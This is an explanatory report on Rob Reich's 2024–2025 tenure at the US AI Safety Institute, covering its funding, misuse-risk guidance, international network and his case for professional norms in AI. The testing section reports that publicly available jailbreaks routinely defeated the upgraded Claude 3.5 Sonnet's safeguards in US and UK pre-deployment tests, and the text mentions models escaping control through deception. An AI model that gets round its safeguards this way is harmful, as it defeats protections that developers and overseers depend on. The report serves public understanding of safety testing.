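# Rob Reich at the US AI Safety Institute, 2024–2025

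## How the institute began and what Reich was hired to do, 2023 to April 2024

Rob Reich is a political philosopher at Stanford University. He was senior advisor to the US AI Safety Institute (the institute) from April 2024 until 17 January 2025, the last working day before Donald Trump's second inauguration. The institute was a small office inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the measurement and standards agency of the US Department of Commerce. Its job was to test the most capable AI models, known as frontier models, and to build up a science of AI safety. Reich is not the Robert Reich who was Secretary of Labor in the 1990s, although his official NIST staff page, *Robert Reich* (2024), uses the longer form of his name.

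In *The Role of AISIs in AI Governance*, a talk to AI safety researchers near San Francisco, Reich (2025) said that he was about the institute's fifth hire and cautioned that he had no deep technical skill. Most of what he has said publicly about the job comes from that talk, which he gave two months after leaving, and from one interview in the month he started. He gave the talk largely from memory, and at a few points what he said differs from the documents.

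In the early 2010s Reich saw record numbers of Stanford students move into computer science, and he worried that many went from their first term to a start-up without thinking much about policy. He began teaching a course on ethics, policy and technological change with the computer scientist Mehran Sahami and a fellow political scientist. The course led to the book *System Error*, to classes for people already in the tech industry, and eventually to AI safety and his job at the institute.

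### From voluntary promises to a government office

The institute grew out of voluntary commitments by AI companies, which no law enforced. On 21 July 2023 the Biden White House announced the first of these, from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The companies agreed to test their systems before release, partly with independent experts, and to look especially at biological and cyber risks. They also agreed to protect their unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), develop ways of marking AI-generated content, and report publicly on what their systems could and could not do. Eight more companies, including Nvidia, IBM and Palantir, signed up in September. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) called the commitments "an important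 bridge to government action".

In his talk, Reich described a more specific bargain, in which companies agreed to give the government access to their newest models before deployment so that it could test them. The published text contains no such promise. The closest commitments in AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), an archive copy of the July announcement, are to "internal and external security testing" and to sharing information on risks with governments. The terms of access came later, in separate agreements between the institute and individual companies. Reich told his audience that he had no direct insight into the 2023 negotiations, so he may have conflated the commitments with the later agreements.

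Reich thought the companies signed because their own staff knew how fast the models were improving and how other people might misuse them. If a government body ran some of the tests, a company could say that it was not the only judge of its own models, and it would have some protection against liability if a disaster happened. Reich concluded that the negotiation had not been difficult. He was not present for it and was reasoning from the companies' incentives. His theory explains why a company would welcome a test better than it explains why a company would act on a bad result.

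On 30 October 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring reports from companies building "dual-use foundation models" (Federal Register, 2023). The order defined these models by the danger they could pose, for example by making it much easier for non-experts to produce biological or nuclear weapons, by automating powerful cyberattacks, or by escaping human control through deception. As a temporary rule, the requirement covered any model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, with a lower threshold for models trained mainly on biological data. Companies had to report on their training runs, the security of their model weights, and the results of red teaming (testing a model by trying to make it do harmful or forbidden things).

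The order also gave NIST 270 days to write guidelines for safe AI development and red teaming, and to start work on guidance for evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do or what harm it could help cause. The reporting duty depended on this work, since companies were to report how their models performed in tests based on NIST's guidance. The deadline fell in late July 2024, a little over three months after Reich's appointment.

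Vice President Kamala Harris announced the institute two days after the signing, in a speech at the US embassy in London. The next day she joined the first global AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park. In *Remarks by the Vice President on the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, Harris (2023) promised an institute that would "create rigorous standards to test the safety of AI models". She wanted safety to cover engineered bioweapons and also harms such as a pensioner losing his health cover because of a faulty algorithm. She also trusted the companies less than Reich's theory would suggest. She said their voluntary commitments were only an initial step because, without regulation and strong oversight, some technology companies put profit ahead of their customers' wellbeing.

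The first plans for the institute were broad. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Department of Commerce to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023) listed standards for authenticating AI-generated content alongside the testing of advanced models. The White House's *Vice President Harris Announces New U.S. Initiatives* (2023) promised technical guidance for regulators on watermarking, algorithmic discrimination and privacy. In 2025, Reich gave a narrower summary, saying that the institute existed chiefly to run tests under the voluntary commitments, mostly on matters of national security. His summary describes what the institute became and omits much of what its founders announced.

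### The people

Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo named Elizabeth Kelly as director in February 2024, TIME reported. Kelly had advised Biden on economic policy and had worked on the executive order from the beginning. She said her first priority would be the tasks the order had given to NIST. Elham Tabassi, already at NIST, became chief technology officer and took charge of the technical programmes. Raimondo also launched a consortium under the institute, which NIST described as a way to bring together companies, academics, government researchers and civil society organisations. It soon had more than 200 members.

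Raimondo filled the remaining senior posts on 16 April. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute* has the full list. Paul Christiano became head of AI safety, with the job of designing and running tests of frontier models for capabilities of national security concern. At OpenAI he had pioneered reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training a model on people's judgements of its answers, and he had gone on to found the non-profit Alignment Research Center. Adam Russell, from the University of Southern California, became chief vision officer. Mara Quintero Campbell, a Commerce official, became acting chief operating officer and chief of staff, and Mark Latonero came over from the White House science office as head of international engagement. (Reich in his talk called Christiano the chief technology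 officer, but in April 2024 that was Tabassi's title.)

As senior advisor, Reich was to advise the institute and "lead engagement with civil society organizations", so that its work would reflect a diversity of views. He explained the reasoning that month in an interview with Stanford Impact Labs, *Stanford's Rob Reich to Serve as Senior Advisor*. By civil society he meant professional associations, non-profits, universities and interest groups. Most experts on frontier models work for the companies that build them, so an institute that consulted only experts would hear mostly from industry. He thought a democratic government that sets standards has to consult more widely. In 2025 he rarely returned to this part of the job and talked mainly about tests, international work and the norms of the AI profession.

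### A professor on loan, and an office short of money

Reich told an audience in 2025 that one of his chief qualifications was that he "didn't cost the government anything". Stanford lent him to the institute, where he worked full time during his sabbatical. He said that people from other countries often find this arrangement mystifying, and that as a political scientist he also found it strange that American law lets outside organizations pay for people to become full-time federal employees.

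He did not name the law, but his description fits the Intergovernmental Personnel Act. The Office of Personnel Management, which oversees federal hiring, sets out the rules in *Intergovernment Personnel Act*. A university, a state government or certain other bodies can lend someone to a federal agency under a written agreement if the person has held a career post with the lender for at least 90 days. The loan can last two years, and the head of the agency can extend it by two more. The two sides negotiate who pays, and the agency may cover all, some or none of the cost. The person may take a temporary federal appointment and count as a federal employee while it lasts, or go "on detail" and remain an employee of the lender in most respects. Federal conflict-of-interest law applies in both cases.

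The Office of Evaluation Sciences, a federal research office, has borrowed dozens of people this way. Its guide, the *Intergovernmental Personnel Act Toolkit* (2024), describes a case much like Reich's, in which an academic is on sabbatical and the agency may not need to reimburse anyone. Stanford's own programme, Scholars in Service, also helped make his leave possible.

The institute had little money, so a senior advisor who cost it nothing was valuable. Reich compared the institute with the team that the Commerce Department had built under the CHIPS Act, the 2022 law that subsidises semiconductor manufacturing. He said the institute "never was congressionally authorized or funded" and ran on "couch change" from the department's budget. He recalled that it had about 20 to 25 people in the summer of 2024.

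He is right that Congress never authorised the institute, but Congress did fund it. An authorisation is a law that establishes a body or programme and gives it a purpose, while an appropriation lets an agency spend money. A section of a Senate bill, the *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2024*, would have authorised the institute, but the bill did not become law. The spending package for the 2024 fiscal year included up to $10 million for the institute. In the Office of Senator Todd Young's *Young, Colleagues Lead Effort to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2024), two Republicans and two Democrats welcomed this as initial funding, partly for hiring experts in red teaming and evaluation. Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, called it a "down payment" in Senate Democrats' *Majority Leader Schumer Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Funding*.

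The $10 million for the institute came out of NIST's existing research budget, which Congress had just cut from $890 million to $857 million, according to *NIST Budget Update*, a set of slides by a NIST official (Szakal, 2024). NIST could spend a little over 1 per cent of the smaller sum on the institute, and would have to cut other work to do so. The agency's total budget fell by about 10 per cent in the same year, with the largest cuts to buildings and facilities. Congress kept both the research cut and the $10 million ceiling in place for 2025, according to a coalition letter published by the advocacy group Public Knowledge (2025).

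The administration asked for much more, an additional $47.7 million for NIST's AI work in 2025. NIST's director, Laurie Locascio, said in May that things would be "very, very tough" without additional funding for the institute, according to Axios' *House GOP budget proposals fall short for tech agencies* (2024). In July, the managers of the Technology Modernization Fund, which funds technology projects across the federal government, announced another $10 million for the institute, matching the amount Congress had allowed, according to GSA's *Technology Modernization Fund announces investments in nuclear safety and AI governance* (2024).

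### What Reich expected in April 2024

Reich had barely started the job when he spoke to Stanford Impact Labs, so the interview describes his hopes. He called the institute a "start-up" inside a long-established department and gave two reasons why it existed. The first was that governments did not want to repeat their mistake with social media. Many people believe, he said, that governments missed their chance in the 2010s to contain its harms to privacy, its misinformation and its child pornography. The second was that AI models were improving quickly, yet even the people who built them did not understand them well. He thought a science of AI safety had to be developed before anyone could make the models safe for wide use, and he saw this as one of the institute's most important missions.

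He thought the government was badly placed to do it alone. This might be the first time in American history, he said, that a frontier technology had been "funded, designed, and developed entirely outside the purview of government". Investors paid for the models and companies built them, so officials could see little of the work. He was right to say "might", because the telephone and the aeroplane also began in private hands, and Washington has paid for plenty of AI research, including a network of 25 national AI research institutes by 2023. But his practical point is still sound, since the knowledge of how frontier models behave sat inside a few firms and the government would have to ask for it.

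Reich said of the institute, "It is not a regulatory body." It would work alongside the companies, test current and future models, and bring together technical experts to agree on standards. The tests would examine whether someone could use a model to design a weapon of mass destruction or to hack into a company or a government, and whether the model would amplify bias and discrimination. By March 2025 he no longer mentioned bias when he described what the tests were for. The institute's role reflected his view of AI governance, in which government law and policy work together with professional norms, the rules of conduct that members of a profession expect of each other and enforce through reputation. An institute of this sort can do very little about a company that refuses to cooperate. Reich would presumably have answered, as he did about the voluntary commitments, that the companies had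 their own reasons to take part.

Reich himself asked whether insisting on safety hinders innovation, or whether people have to trust AI before companies can go on innovating with it. Harris had already dismissed the conflict between protecting the public and advancing innovation as a "false choice". Reich left the question open, as one that ordinary people ought to ask about the institute and that a philosopher might help them think through. The answer depends largely on whether people avoid AI systems they do not trust, which he did not discuss. If they do avoid them, testing helps the industry grow; if they adopt the systems anyway, testing is mainly a burden on it, and the case for testing has to rest on the harm it prevents.

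Reich made modest claims for philosophy. He cited the political philosopher John Rawls's remark that a politician looks to the next election, a statesman to the next generation and a philosopher to the indefinite future. He said he hoped to help colleagues see which questions were worth asking and which values they were trading against each other, not to issue policy guidance for the next Congress. His example was the AI agent, a system that acts on a person's behalf. A chatbot asked what to cook for ten guests suggests a menu, whereas an agent would plan a Mediterranean dinner, buy the ingredients and have them delivered by Friday evening. "I want to believe that philosophers have something to contribute" to a world in which people deal with such machines, he said, but he did not specify what.

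Reich also had a more personal reason for going, which was that he had always wanted to work in the federal government. He had been a public school teacher before graduate school. After 25 years at Stanford, he felt he understood what influence a university has over technology and wanted to find out what the government could do.

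## Testing models and building an international network, April 2024 to January 2025

In his 2025 talk, Reich divided the institute's work into three parts: advancing the science of AI safety, developing and running tests of frontier models, and spreading the practice of AI safety at home and abroad. His list roughly follows the strategic vision that Raimondo adopted in May 2024, a month after he arrived. Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted Strategic Vision for Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute (AISI)* summarises its goals as advancing the science, demonstrating safe practices and supporting global coordination. Testing was a means to those goals, alongside research and written guidelines. Reich listed testing separately and hardly mentioned the guidelines. Kelly, the director, gave testing, guidance and research equal weight in a July interview at CSIS, a Washington think tank (*The U.S.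 Vision for AI Safety*, 2024). The guidelines deserve more attention than Reich gave them, because they are the best evidence of what he meant by a science of safety.

### What is wrong with red teaming

Reich's main complaint about the field was that companies "sort of make up the structure and content of red teaming from scratch", as he told Stanford Impact Labs in April 2024. A year later he was harsher, calling their approach a "throw spaghetti at the wall practice" and an example of the field's "preposterously immature standards". He accepted that red teaming was useful, but objected that companies had no common method, so nobody outside could compare or repeat their results. If a company reports that its red team found nothing serious, a reader cannot tell whether the model is hard to misuse or the team lacked the time or expertise to find problems.

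People in the field do not agree on what "red teaming" means. Christina Knight, a former policy adviser at the institute, defined it in a podcast, Frazier, Knight and Patja's *Christina Knight on AI Safety Institutes and Testing Frontier AI Models* (2025). She uses the term both for open-ended probing, which may turn up risks that nobody had thought of, and for targeted attempts to make a model break a particular rule. Reich's complaint applies better to targeted attempts, where a tester can fix the goal in advance and someone else can repeat the exercise. Some open-ended probing is still worthwhile, since a tester cannot write a protocol for a danger that nobody has imagined.

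The institute published its alternative, a draft titled *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, in July 2024, in time for the deadline in Biden's executive order. The draft gives voluntary guidance, mainly for the companies that build the models. Its seven objectives range from anticipating misuse before a company develops a model to reporting publicly on the risks. The objective on measurement closely addresses Reich's complaint. A company that tests its model's capabilities should list the tasks, provide a sample of the data and describe the method "in enough detail to reproduce it". It should also keep the test material out of the model's training data.

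The company should set the goal of red teaming beforehand and use outside experts with no conflicts of interest. It should compare the team's skill, resources and time with those of a real attacker, and allow for any gap when interpreting the result. It should also state how long the result is meant to hold, because new ways around a model's safeguards keep becoming public. Before claiming that misuse is unlikely, a company should check that a well-resourced team tried to misuse the model and failed.

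A test can meet all these conditions and still be a poor measure of danger. According to the draft, the link between a measured capability and real harm is often unclear. Someone who wants to build a biological weapon also needs equipment, materials and a way to spread it, none of which a model's score on biology questions measures. Two laboratories could run the same test, get the same score and both misjudge the risk. Reich wanted tests that were empirically sound as well as replicable, and soundness is harder to achieve.

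The draft did not cover bias, discrimination or hallucination (false information generated by a model), and referred companies to other guidelines for those. Three months earlier, Reich had said the institute would test for bias, so this part of the narrowing began early in his time there.

Kelly expected to finish the guidance by the end of 2024. Instead, the institute issued a second draft on 15 January 2025, two days before Reich left. The institute had received comments from more than 70 experts in industry, universities and civil society, according to NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*. The new draft added appendices on evaluation methods, cybersecurity, and chemical and biological misuse. It also put more weight on marginal risk, the danger a model adds to what people could already do without it, and gave more advice to developers who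 let anyone download their models.

The AI Alliance, which IBM and Meta founded to promote open AI development, wrote that NIST had adopted many of the recommendations in its comments. In its *Comments on US AISI Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that works on the dangers of very capable AI, had asked for future guidance on accidents and on models that pursue aims their makers did not intend. NIST's list of main changes includes neither subject.

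### The agreements and one test

In July 2024 Kelly said that all the leading developers had committed to work with the institute on testing. The formal agreements announced on 29 August covered two of them, OpenAI and Anthropic. Each company signed a memorandum giving the institute access to its major new models before and after public release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. The institute and the companies would also research how to measure and reduce risks together, and the institute would work with its UK counterpart to suggest safety improvements. Jackson (2024) pointed out in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* that the memoranda are not legally binding. Nothing in NIST's announcement allows the institute to delay a release or obliges a company to take its advice.

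Reich said that Paul Christiano, the head of AI safety, was mainly responsible for the tests and the detailed terms of access. The models the institute tested under these arrangements included an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released on 22 October 2024. The US and UK institutes ran separate tests during a limited period before the release and gave Anthropic their initial findings. They published the full report, US AISI and UK AISI (2024), on 19 November, four weeks after the release.

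The institutes tested the model's abilities in biology, hacking, and software and AI development, as well as the strength of its safeguards. In many tests the model worked as an agent. It received a task and software tools and proposed a command, which the testers' system ran in a sealed-off computer environment. The model then received the output and proposed its next step, and this repeated until it finished the task or ran out of steps. The testers first tried this on practice tasks, read the results and fixed problems that might have held the model back. For comparison, they also tested the previous Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-preview, though they did not run every model on every test. In the hacking tests below, a task counted as solved if the model succeeded in at least one of ten attempts.

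| Test | Upgraded Sonnet | Best comparison model |
|---|---|---|
| 40 public hacking challenges (US) | 32.5% | 35% |
| 29 hacking tasks at the level of a technical non-expert (UK) | 90% | 82% |
| 14 hacking tasks at the level of a cybersecurity apprentice (UK) | 36% | 29% |
| 9 tasks in improving a machine-learning model (US; average score, where 100% is the best human result) | 57% | 48% |
| Software engineering tasks (UK) | 66% | 64% |
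| General reasoning tasks (UK) | 47% | 35% |

Several of these gaps are too small to mean much. On the apprentice-level tasks, the scores of 36 and 29 per cent represent a difference of one task, five solved against four. The difference on the US hacking challenges was smaller than the measurement error, and the lead in machine learning was not statistically significant. The absolute results are more informative. No model solved a US challenge that had taken the fastest human team more than 75 minutes. UK testers also gave the new Sonnet hints on tasks it had failed. In one case, it could not write a working exploit even when given the correct line of attack and some skeleton code.

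The US institute tested the model's biology skills with more than 1,100 multiple-choice questions about practical research tasks. The model did clearly worse than human experts on laboratory protocols, cloning DNA and reading scientific figures, and about as well on reading tables. It slightly outperformed them on questions about DNA and protein sequences, but only when it could use standard bioinformatics software. Testing it without that software would have underestimated what a real user could do. The questions did not cover biological weapons, and the UK institute did not publish its biology results.

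NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* reported that publicly available jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's restrictions, defeated the model's safeguards in most of the US cases. The UK team could also get past them routinely. Researchers had already found the same weakness in other companies' models. NIST's summary does not describe any changes Anthropic made in response, so it is hard to tell whether the test made the model any safer.

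The American half of the exercise was fairly replicable, judged by the institute's own guidance. It used public sets of questions and challenges, and the report lists the tools, the number of attempts and the margins of error. Outsiders cannot repeat much of the British half, because experts wrote 32 of its 47 hacking tasks privately. The UK institute had a good reason to do this, because developers may train a model on public tests, deliberately or not, and the model then scores well because it has seen the answers. Reich wanted tests that anyone could repeat and did not discuss this drawback of public tests. A government tester probably needs both public tests that others can check and private ones that no model has seen.

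### Why companies welcome tests, and what the public hears

Reich said companies would accept outside tests because each could then say "we are not grading our own homework". He called the arrangement incentive-compatible, an economist's term meaning that each party serves its own interest by taking part. Kelly made a similar case to CSIS, saying that companies wanted to get safety right because an accident could block innovation. When her interviewer asked why, in that case, the government needed to be involved at all, she replied that the stakes were very high, that laboratories were following different standards, and that the government could offer companies its expertise on weapons and cyberattacks.

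Some evidence supports Reich's view. Anthropic's publication on the new model, *Claude 3 Model Card October Addendum*, mentions the institutes' tests as part of the company's work with outside experts and refers to its "ongoing commitment to safety". Reich also said that no company had withdrawn from the voluntary framework by the time he left. That is weaker evidence than it sounds, because staying in required little of a company when the agreements were not binding and a poor result did not delay a release.

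His claim that testing helps protect a company from liability is more doubtful. A company could cite an outside test to show that it had taken care, but if the test found that its safeguards fail, someone suing the company could use the report to help show that it knew about the failure.

The same incentive could lead people to see the institute as "a safety certification agency" putting its stamp on models, which Reich said he often worried about. He and his colleagues were "always at pains" to deny this. He said they ran a narrow range of tests on specific risks, and that these tests had no bearing on the broader, ordinary uses of AI. US AISI and UK AISI gave the same warning near the front of their report, telling readers not to take the results as a sign that a model was "safe or appropriate for release". They called their findings preliminary and warned that real users, with more time,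 would probably find better ways to use the model and to break its safeguards.

Some people misread the test anyway. On 7 November, Campus Technology's *Anthropic Releases Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Haiku* (2024) reported that Anthropic had worked with the two institutes "to ensure Claude 3.5 Sonnet adheres to ASL-2 safety standards". ASL-2 is a level in Anthropic's own safety policy, and the institutes were not responsible for certifying it. Their report, with its disclaimer, came out 12 days later. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, later drew a sweeping conclusion in the other direction. Its *Bio Risks and Broken Guardrails* found in the report "alarming questions about the state of AI safety". The jailbreak results give some support for that conclusion, but the biology questions, which did not deal with weapons, give much less.

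The institute's own case for testing made the problem worse. "Safety promotes trust, which promotes adoption, which drives innovation," Kelly said in July, and she spoke of helping companies make sure that they were "deploying safe models". This reasoning depends on people trusting a model more because the government has tested it, which the disclaimer tells them not to do. Knight told Frazier and colleagues that a test of the underlying model cannot guarantee safety later on, because safety depends on who is using the model, how and in what setting.

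A voluntary scheme could reduce this risk, though probably not remove it. The institute could publish its results on the day a model comes out, and its agreements could limit how companies describe the tests in their publicity. But a company gains most from a test when the public reads too much into it, and an institute that relies on companies for access has a reason not to correct them too publicly. Compulsory tests would end the dependence on companies' goodwill, though people may well still treat a model that has been through a legally required test as approved, however narrow the test was.

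### The international network

Reich said that during his roughly ten months there, the third line of work was mostly helping to launch the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Governments had agreed on the idea at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Kelly joked that its purpose was to "bring the nerds together", so that technical staff could share research, avoid duplicating work and agree on how to measure the same things. Companies would then not have to satisfy a different test in every country, even if governments accepted different levels of risk.

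The Commerce and State Departments launched the network in San Francisco on 20 November, two weeks after the presidential election. Its ten members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States, which became the first chair. China was not a member. According to NIST's fact sheet on the launch (2024), the members agreed on a mission statement and a shared basis for assessing risk, under which assessments should be transparent and reproducible, among other things.

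The network had already run a pilot joint test of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, led by the American, British and Singaporean institutes. They tested the model's general academic knowledge, its performance in several languages, and its tendency to make things up when answering from a limited set of material. They found that even small differences in method could change the results. This is good evidence for Reich's complaint about red teaming, because if government testers who were trying to coordinate ran into this problem, the results of companies that each invent their own method will be even harder to compare.

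Governments and foundations promised the largest sums, more than $11 million in total, for research on the risks of synthetic content, such as sexual images of children, fraud and impersonation. The United States offered $3.8 million of this through its foreign aid agency, though that money also covered other AI safety work, and South Korea pledged $1.8 million a year for four years. Reich's description of the institute as focused on national security fits most of its testing and the new taskforce it set up with the Defense Department, the National Security Agency and others, but not the network's first research programme.

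### Reich's work with civil society

The public record contains very little about what Reich achieved in his official task of bringing civil society into the institute's work. His clearest public appearance in office was at a NIST symposium at George Washington University on 24 September 2024, where he moderated an hour-long panel on synthetic content. NIST's *Unleashing AI Innovation, Enabling Trust* (2024) lists panellists from Google DeepMind, Adobe, the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, and Thorn, a non-profit that builds technology against child sexual abuse. Only Thorn was a civil society organisation in Reich's sense. He had been in the job for five months, but NIST's *Unleashing AI Innovation, Enabling Trust Symposium Speaker Biographies* (2024) still said that he "will advise" the institute and lead its engagement with civil society.

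Civil society groups took part in the institute's work while Reich was there. The consortium had grown to 280 members by July, and Kelly said it had just set up task forces on subjects such as biosecurity and safeguards. Non-profits commented on the draft guidance, and civil society leaders were due to join the meeting in San Francisco. Reich may have contributed to any of this, but NIST's announcements of the second draft and of the network do not mention him, and he did not claim credit for it in his talk.

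## Why Reich left, and his case for professional standards, January to March 2025

Reich left the institute on Friday 17 January 2025, three days before Trump's inauguration, though in his talk two months later he said it was the day before. He said the choice was his own, but that he had "seriously" considered staying and found the decision difficult.

Reich left mainly because he wanted to spend the rest of his sabbatical on his own projects before returning to Stanford in September. The institute had taken up his sabbatical until then. He also could not tell in January what would happen to the institute, and staying would have meant extending his term. Stanford Impact Labs' announcement, *Rob Reich and Gabriel Weintraub Take Leave from Stanford to Advise Governments*, gave the length of his term as nine months. He was appointed in mid-April 2024, so the term ended in mid-January 2025 and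 he left roughly on schedule.

His uncertainty was reasonable. Trump soon revoked Biden's executive order on AI, and Kelly stepped down as director on 5 February, leaving the institute's direction unclear, according to Insurance Journal's *AI Safety Institute Director Leaves Role* (2025). Reich said in March that a few other colleagues had also left, by choice as far as he knew, and that the vast majority of the staff remained.

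Reich spoke at FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation in Berkeley, on 11 or 12 March (its web pages give both dates). He described the AI Safety Institute and argued that government alone cannot make AI developers act responsibly.

### Law and professional norms

Reich prefers the term "AI governance" to "AI ethics" or "AI policy" because it covers professional norms as well as law. In the talk he illustrated this with digital watermarking, which embeds a signal in AI-generated content so that software can identify it.

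A government could easily pass a law requiring watermarks, he said, but legislators lack the expertise to write the technical standard, and writing it is not their job. Without that standard, he said, the law would be "functionally inert". Someone has to decide whether the mark must survive cropping or a screenshot, who may use the software that detects it, and how often that software may wrongly flag a real photograph. Until then, a company could add a mark that disappears when a user saves the picture in another format, and still claim to have complied.

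The example shows that laws need technical standards, but it gives weaker support to the case for professional norms. NIST could work with outside experts to write a standard for how to watermark images even if the profession had no norms. Norms make developers feel obliged to watermark and think less of colleagues who don't. They matter most where there is no law, or where a regulator cannot see what developers are doing.

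Reich had hoped to use the institute as "a kind of bully pulpit" to urge AI researchers to work out what a responsible professional does. In an interview before he joined, Stanford HAI's *Rob Reich* (2022), he had favored a larger role for the law. He said developers should "of course" have to audit their systems for bias and other dangers, much as builders have to survey the environmental impact of a large project. He also wanted the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that polices workplace discrimination, to look into hiring software. He raised neither idea at FAR.AI, where he was advising researchers on what they could do themselves.

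### The comparison with gene editing

Reich told the researchers that AI is "an immature discipline", which he meant partly as a mild insult. Universities began to organise computer science as a field in the 1950s, and people working in AI gained real power only in the 2000s. Doctors and lawyers have had far longer to develop rules of conduct. In 2022 he had compared AI science to a "late-stage teenager" newly aware of its powers. He pointed out then that hospitals have ethics committees and that review boards vet research on human subjects, but anyone with an AI model can train and release it as they please.

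His main evidence comes from CRISPR, a tool for editing DNA. In his telling, the biochemist Jennifer Doudna, who shared a Nobel Prize for her part in discovering it, at first saw only benefits. A few months later she dreamed that Hitler had come to ask her about the discovery. In the morning she called other leading researchers, and they held an emergency meeting. Six months later they published a call for a voluntary ban on using CRISPR on human embryos or human beings. In 2018 a Chinese scientist, He Jiankui, announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited. Reich said his peers "excommunicated" him, and no conference or journal would have him. Reich then asked whether anyone could think of an AI developer who had suffered professionally for violating a norm of the field without breaking the law, and went on without an answer.

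Events moved more slowly than in Reich's account, and the scientists asked for less. Doudna published her landmark paper in 2012. She had the dream in 2014 and helped to organise the Napa Valley meeting in January 2015, according to the Los Angeles Times (2017). A table in *Moral reasons to edit the human genome* records that the group "strongly discouraged" any clinical use of edits that children would inherit that spring, but supported open research. In December 2015 an international summit called heritable editing "irresponsible" until scientists knew more about the risks and society broadly agreed to it. According to *Do CRISPR Germline Ethics Statements Cut It?*, opinion then began to shift towards permitting such edits once researchers had accurately determined the risks. The norm that He Jiankui broke in 2018 was therefore less firm than the one Reich described.

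Reich is broadly right about the reaction. *The trust game* (Braun and Meacham, 2019) describes a "near universal denunciation" by scientists, ethicists and policymakers, and 122 Chinese scientists signed a statement against He. The shunning took a little while to start, since He still spoke at a summit in Hong Kong days after the news broke. The prison sentence is a bigger problem for Reich's story. Reich said that China imprisoned He "for separate reasons", but the court convicted him of practising medicine illegally for the embryo editing itself. He had broken the law as well as the norm, so his case does not answer the question Reich put to his audience. It is hard to say how much of his punishment came from his profession and how much from the state.

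The norm also failed to prevent the experiment, which led to the birth of three children. A profession can do little about secret work if it punishes people only after they announce their results. But He Jiankui had told a number of people around the world about the experiment in advance, and none of them made it public. *Making sense of it all*, a paper on the ethics of the case, finds reason to believe that earlier disclosure could have stopped at least some of the births.

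Biologists also depend on one another's good opinion in a way that many AI developers do not. An academic biologist needs grants and journals. A developer at an AI company needs an employer, and the public can use the company's model whether or not any journal would print a paper about it. Gene editing has recently begun to resemble AI in this respect. The start-up Preventive raised nearly $30 million in 2025, partly from OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to work on embryo editing, according to 凤凰网's *胚胎基因编辑商业化未止步* (2026), a Chinese summary of Financial Times reporting. Two other start-ups closed, but one had run out of money and the founders of the other had fallen out. A founder of the second has since set up Origin Genomics, which hopes to prove that the benefits of editing disease-causing genes in embryos outweigh the risks, according to Stein's *Making gene-edited babies is illegal*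 (2026).

Professional bodies have responded much as Reich would wish. In May 2025, three of them called for a ten-year global moratorium on heritable editing (Alliance for Regenerative Medicine, *Leading Gene and Cell Therapy Organizations Call for a 10-year Moratorium*, 2025). In November they asked journals, funders and scientific societies to "deny legitimacy and recognition" to anyone who pursues it outside the established rules (ISCT, *Global Scientific Consortium Reaffirms Position on Human Heritable Genome Editing*, 2025). Investors were still funding the work a year later. If investors can weaken a norm in a field that Reich holds up as mature, it will be hard to rely on norms alone in AI, where companies pay for most of the frontier work.

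The biologists could also define what they opposed more easily. Starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo is a single, recognisable act, and AI researchers have not agreed on an equivalent. Reich's candidate in 2022 was a model that claims to predict from someone's face whether they will commit a crime, which he likened to phrenology. Most researchers could probably agree to shun that, but they would find it much harder to treat building ever more capable models as misconduct, because that is the job many of them do.

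Still, Reich's basic observation holds up. The biologists had a norm and enforced it, and he could think of nothing similar in AI. Biologists had also been developing this habit for 40 years. Two of the scientists behind the 2015 letter, Paul Berg and David Baltimore, had helped organise the 1975 Asilomar conference, known for a similar voluntary pause on recombinant DNA research, according to *Emerging ethical perspectives in the clustered regularly interspaced short palindromic repeats genome-editing*.

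### Changing the profession from inside

To speed up the development of professional standards in AI, Reich would start with the professional societies, because researchers make their reputations there. He named NeurIPS and ICML, two of the main machine-learning conferences. He said that a search for safety or security in the abstracts of NeurIPS papers from 2023 and 2024 finds less than 10 per cent of them, and that the overwhelming majority of papers are about advancing what AI can do. He called this "a terrible allocation of human talent".

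He did not give an exact count, and a keyword search is a rough measure. It misses relevant papers that use other words, such as work on how a model arrives at its answers, and it can pick up network security papers that have little to do with AI's dangers. Even a perfect count would measure only what researchers study, not whether their field ever censures anyone.

Reich advised researchers to get elected to the boards of these bodies and see what they could change. He thought it would be a mistake for the Commerce Department to tell NeurIPS what to do. He did not say what a reformed NeurIPS should require of its members, but a scheme he praised in 2022 suggests one answer. Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI required its grant applicants to undergo review by a panel from fields such as anthropology, medicine and philosophy. Researchers put up with the review because they want the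 money. A conference could set similar conditions for accepting papers. These would affect academics and company researchers who want to publish, but not work that a company keeps to itself.

He also wanted to change which jobs people in AI admire. At a staff retreat in the summer of 2024, someone thanked the team for giving up better-paid work in industry. Reich objected that they were working on the century's most consequential technology in the legitimate institutions of the world's most powerful democracy, and asked whether they would really have preferred "a shitty startup". He had made a similar point in 2022, when he noted that young lawyers compete harder for a low-paid job at the Department of Justice than for one in corporate law.

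### Insulation from politics, and China

Reich thinks a democracy needs some public bodies that are devoted to science and partly insulated from party politics and geopolitics. He gave the example of the Federal Reserve, which has important ties to politics but strives to be an independent, expert authority. He wanted the institute to be a similar body, though he accepted that no institution can fully escape politics.

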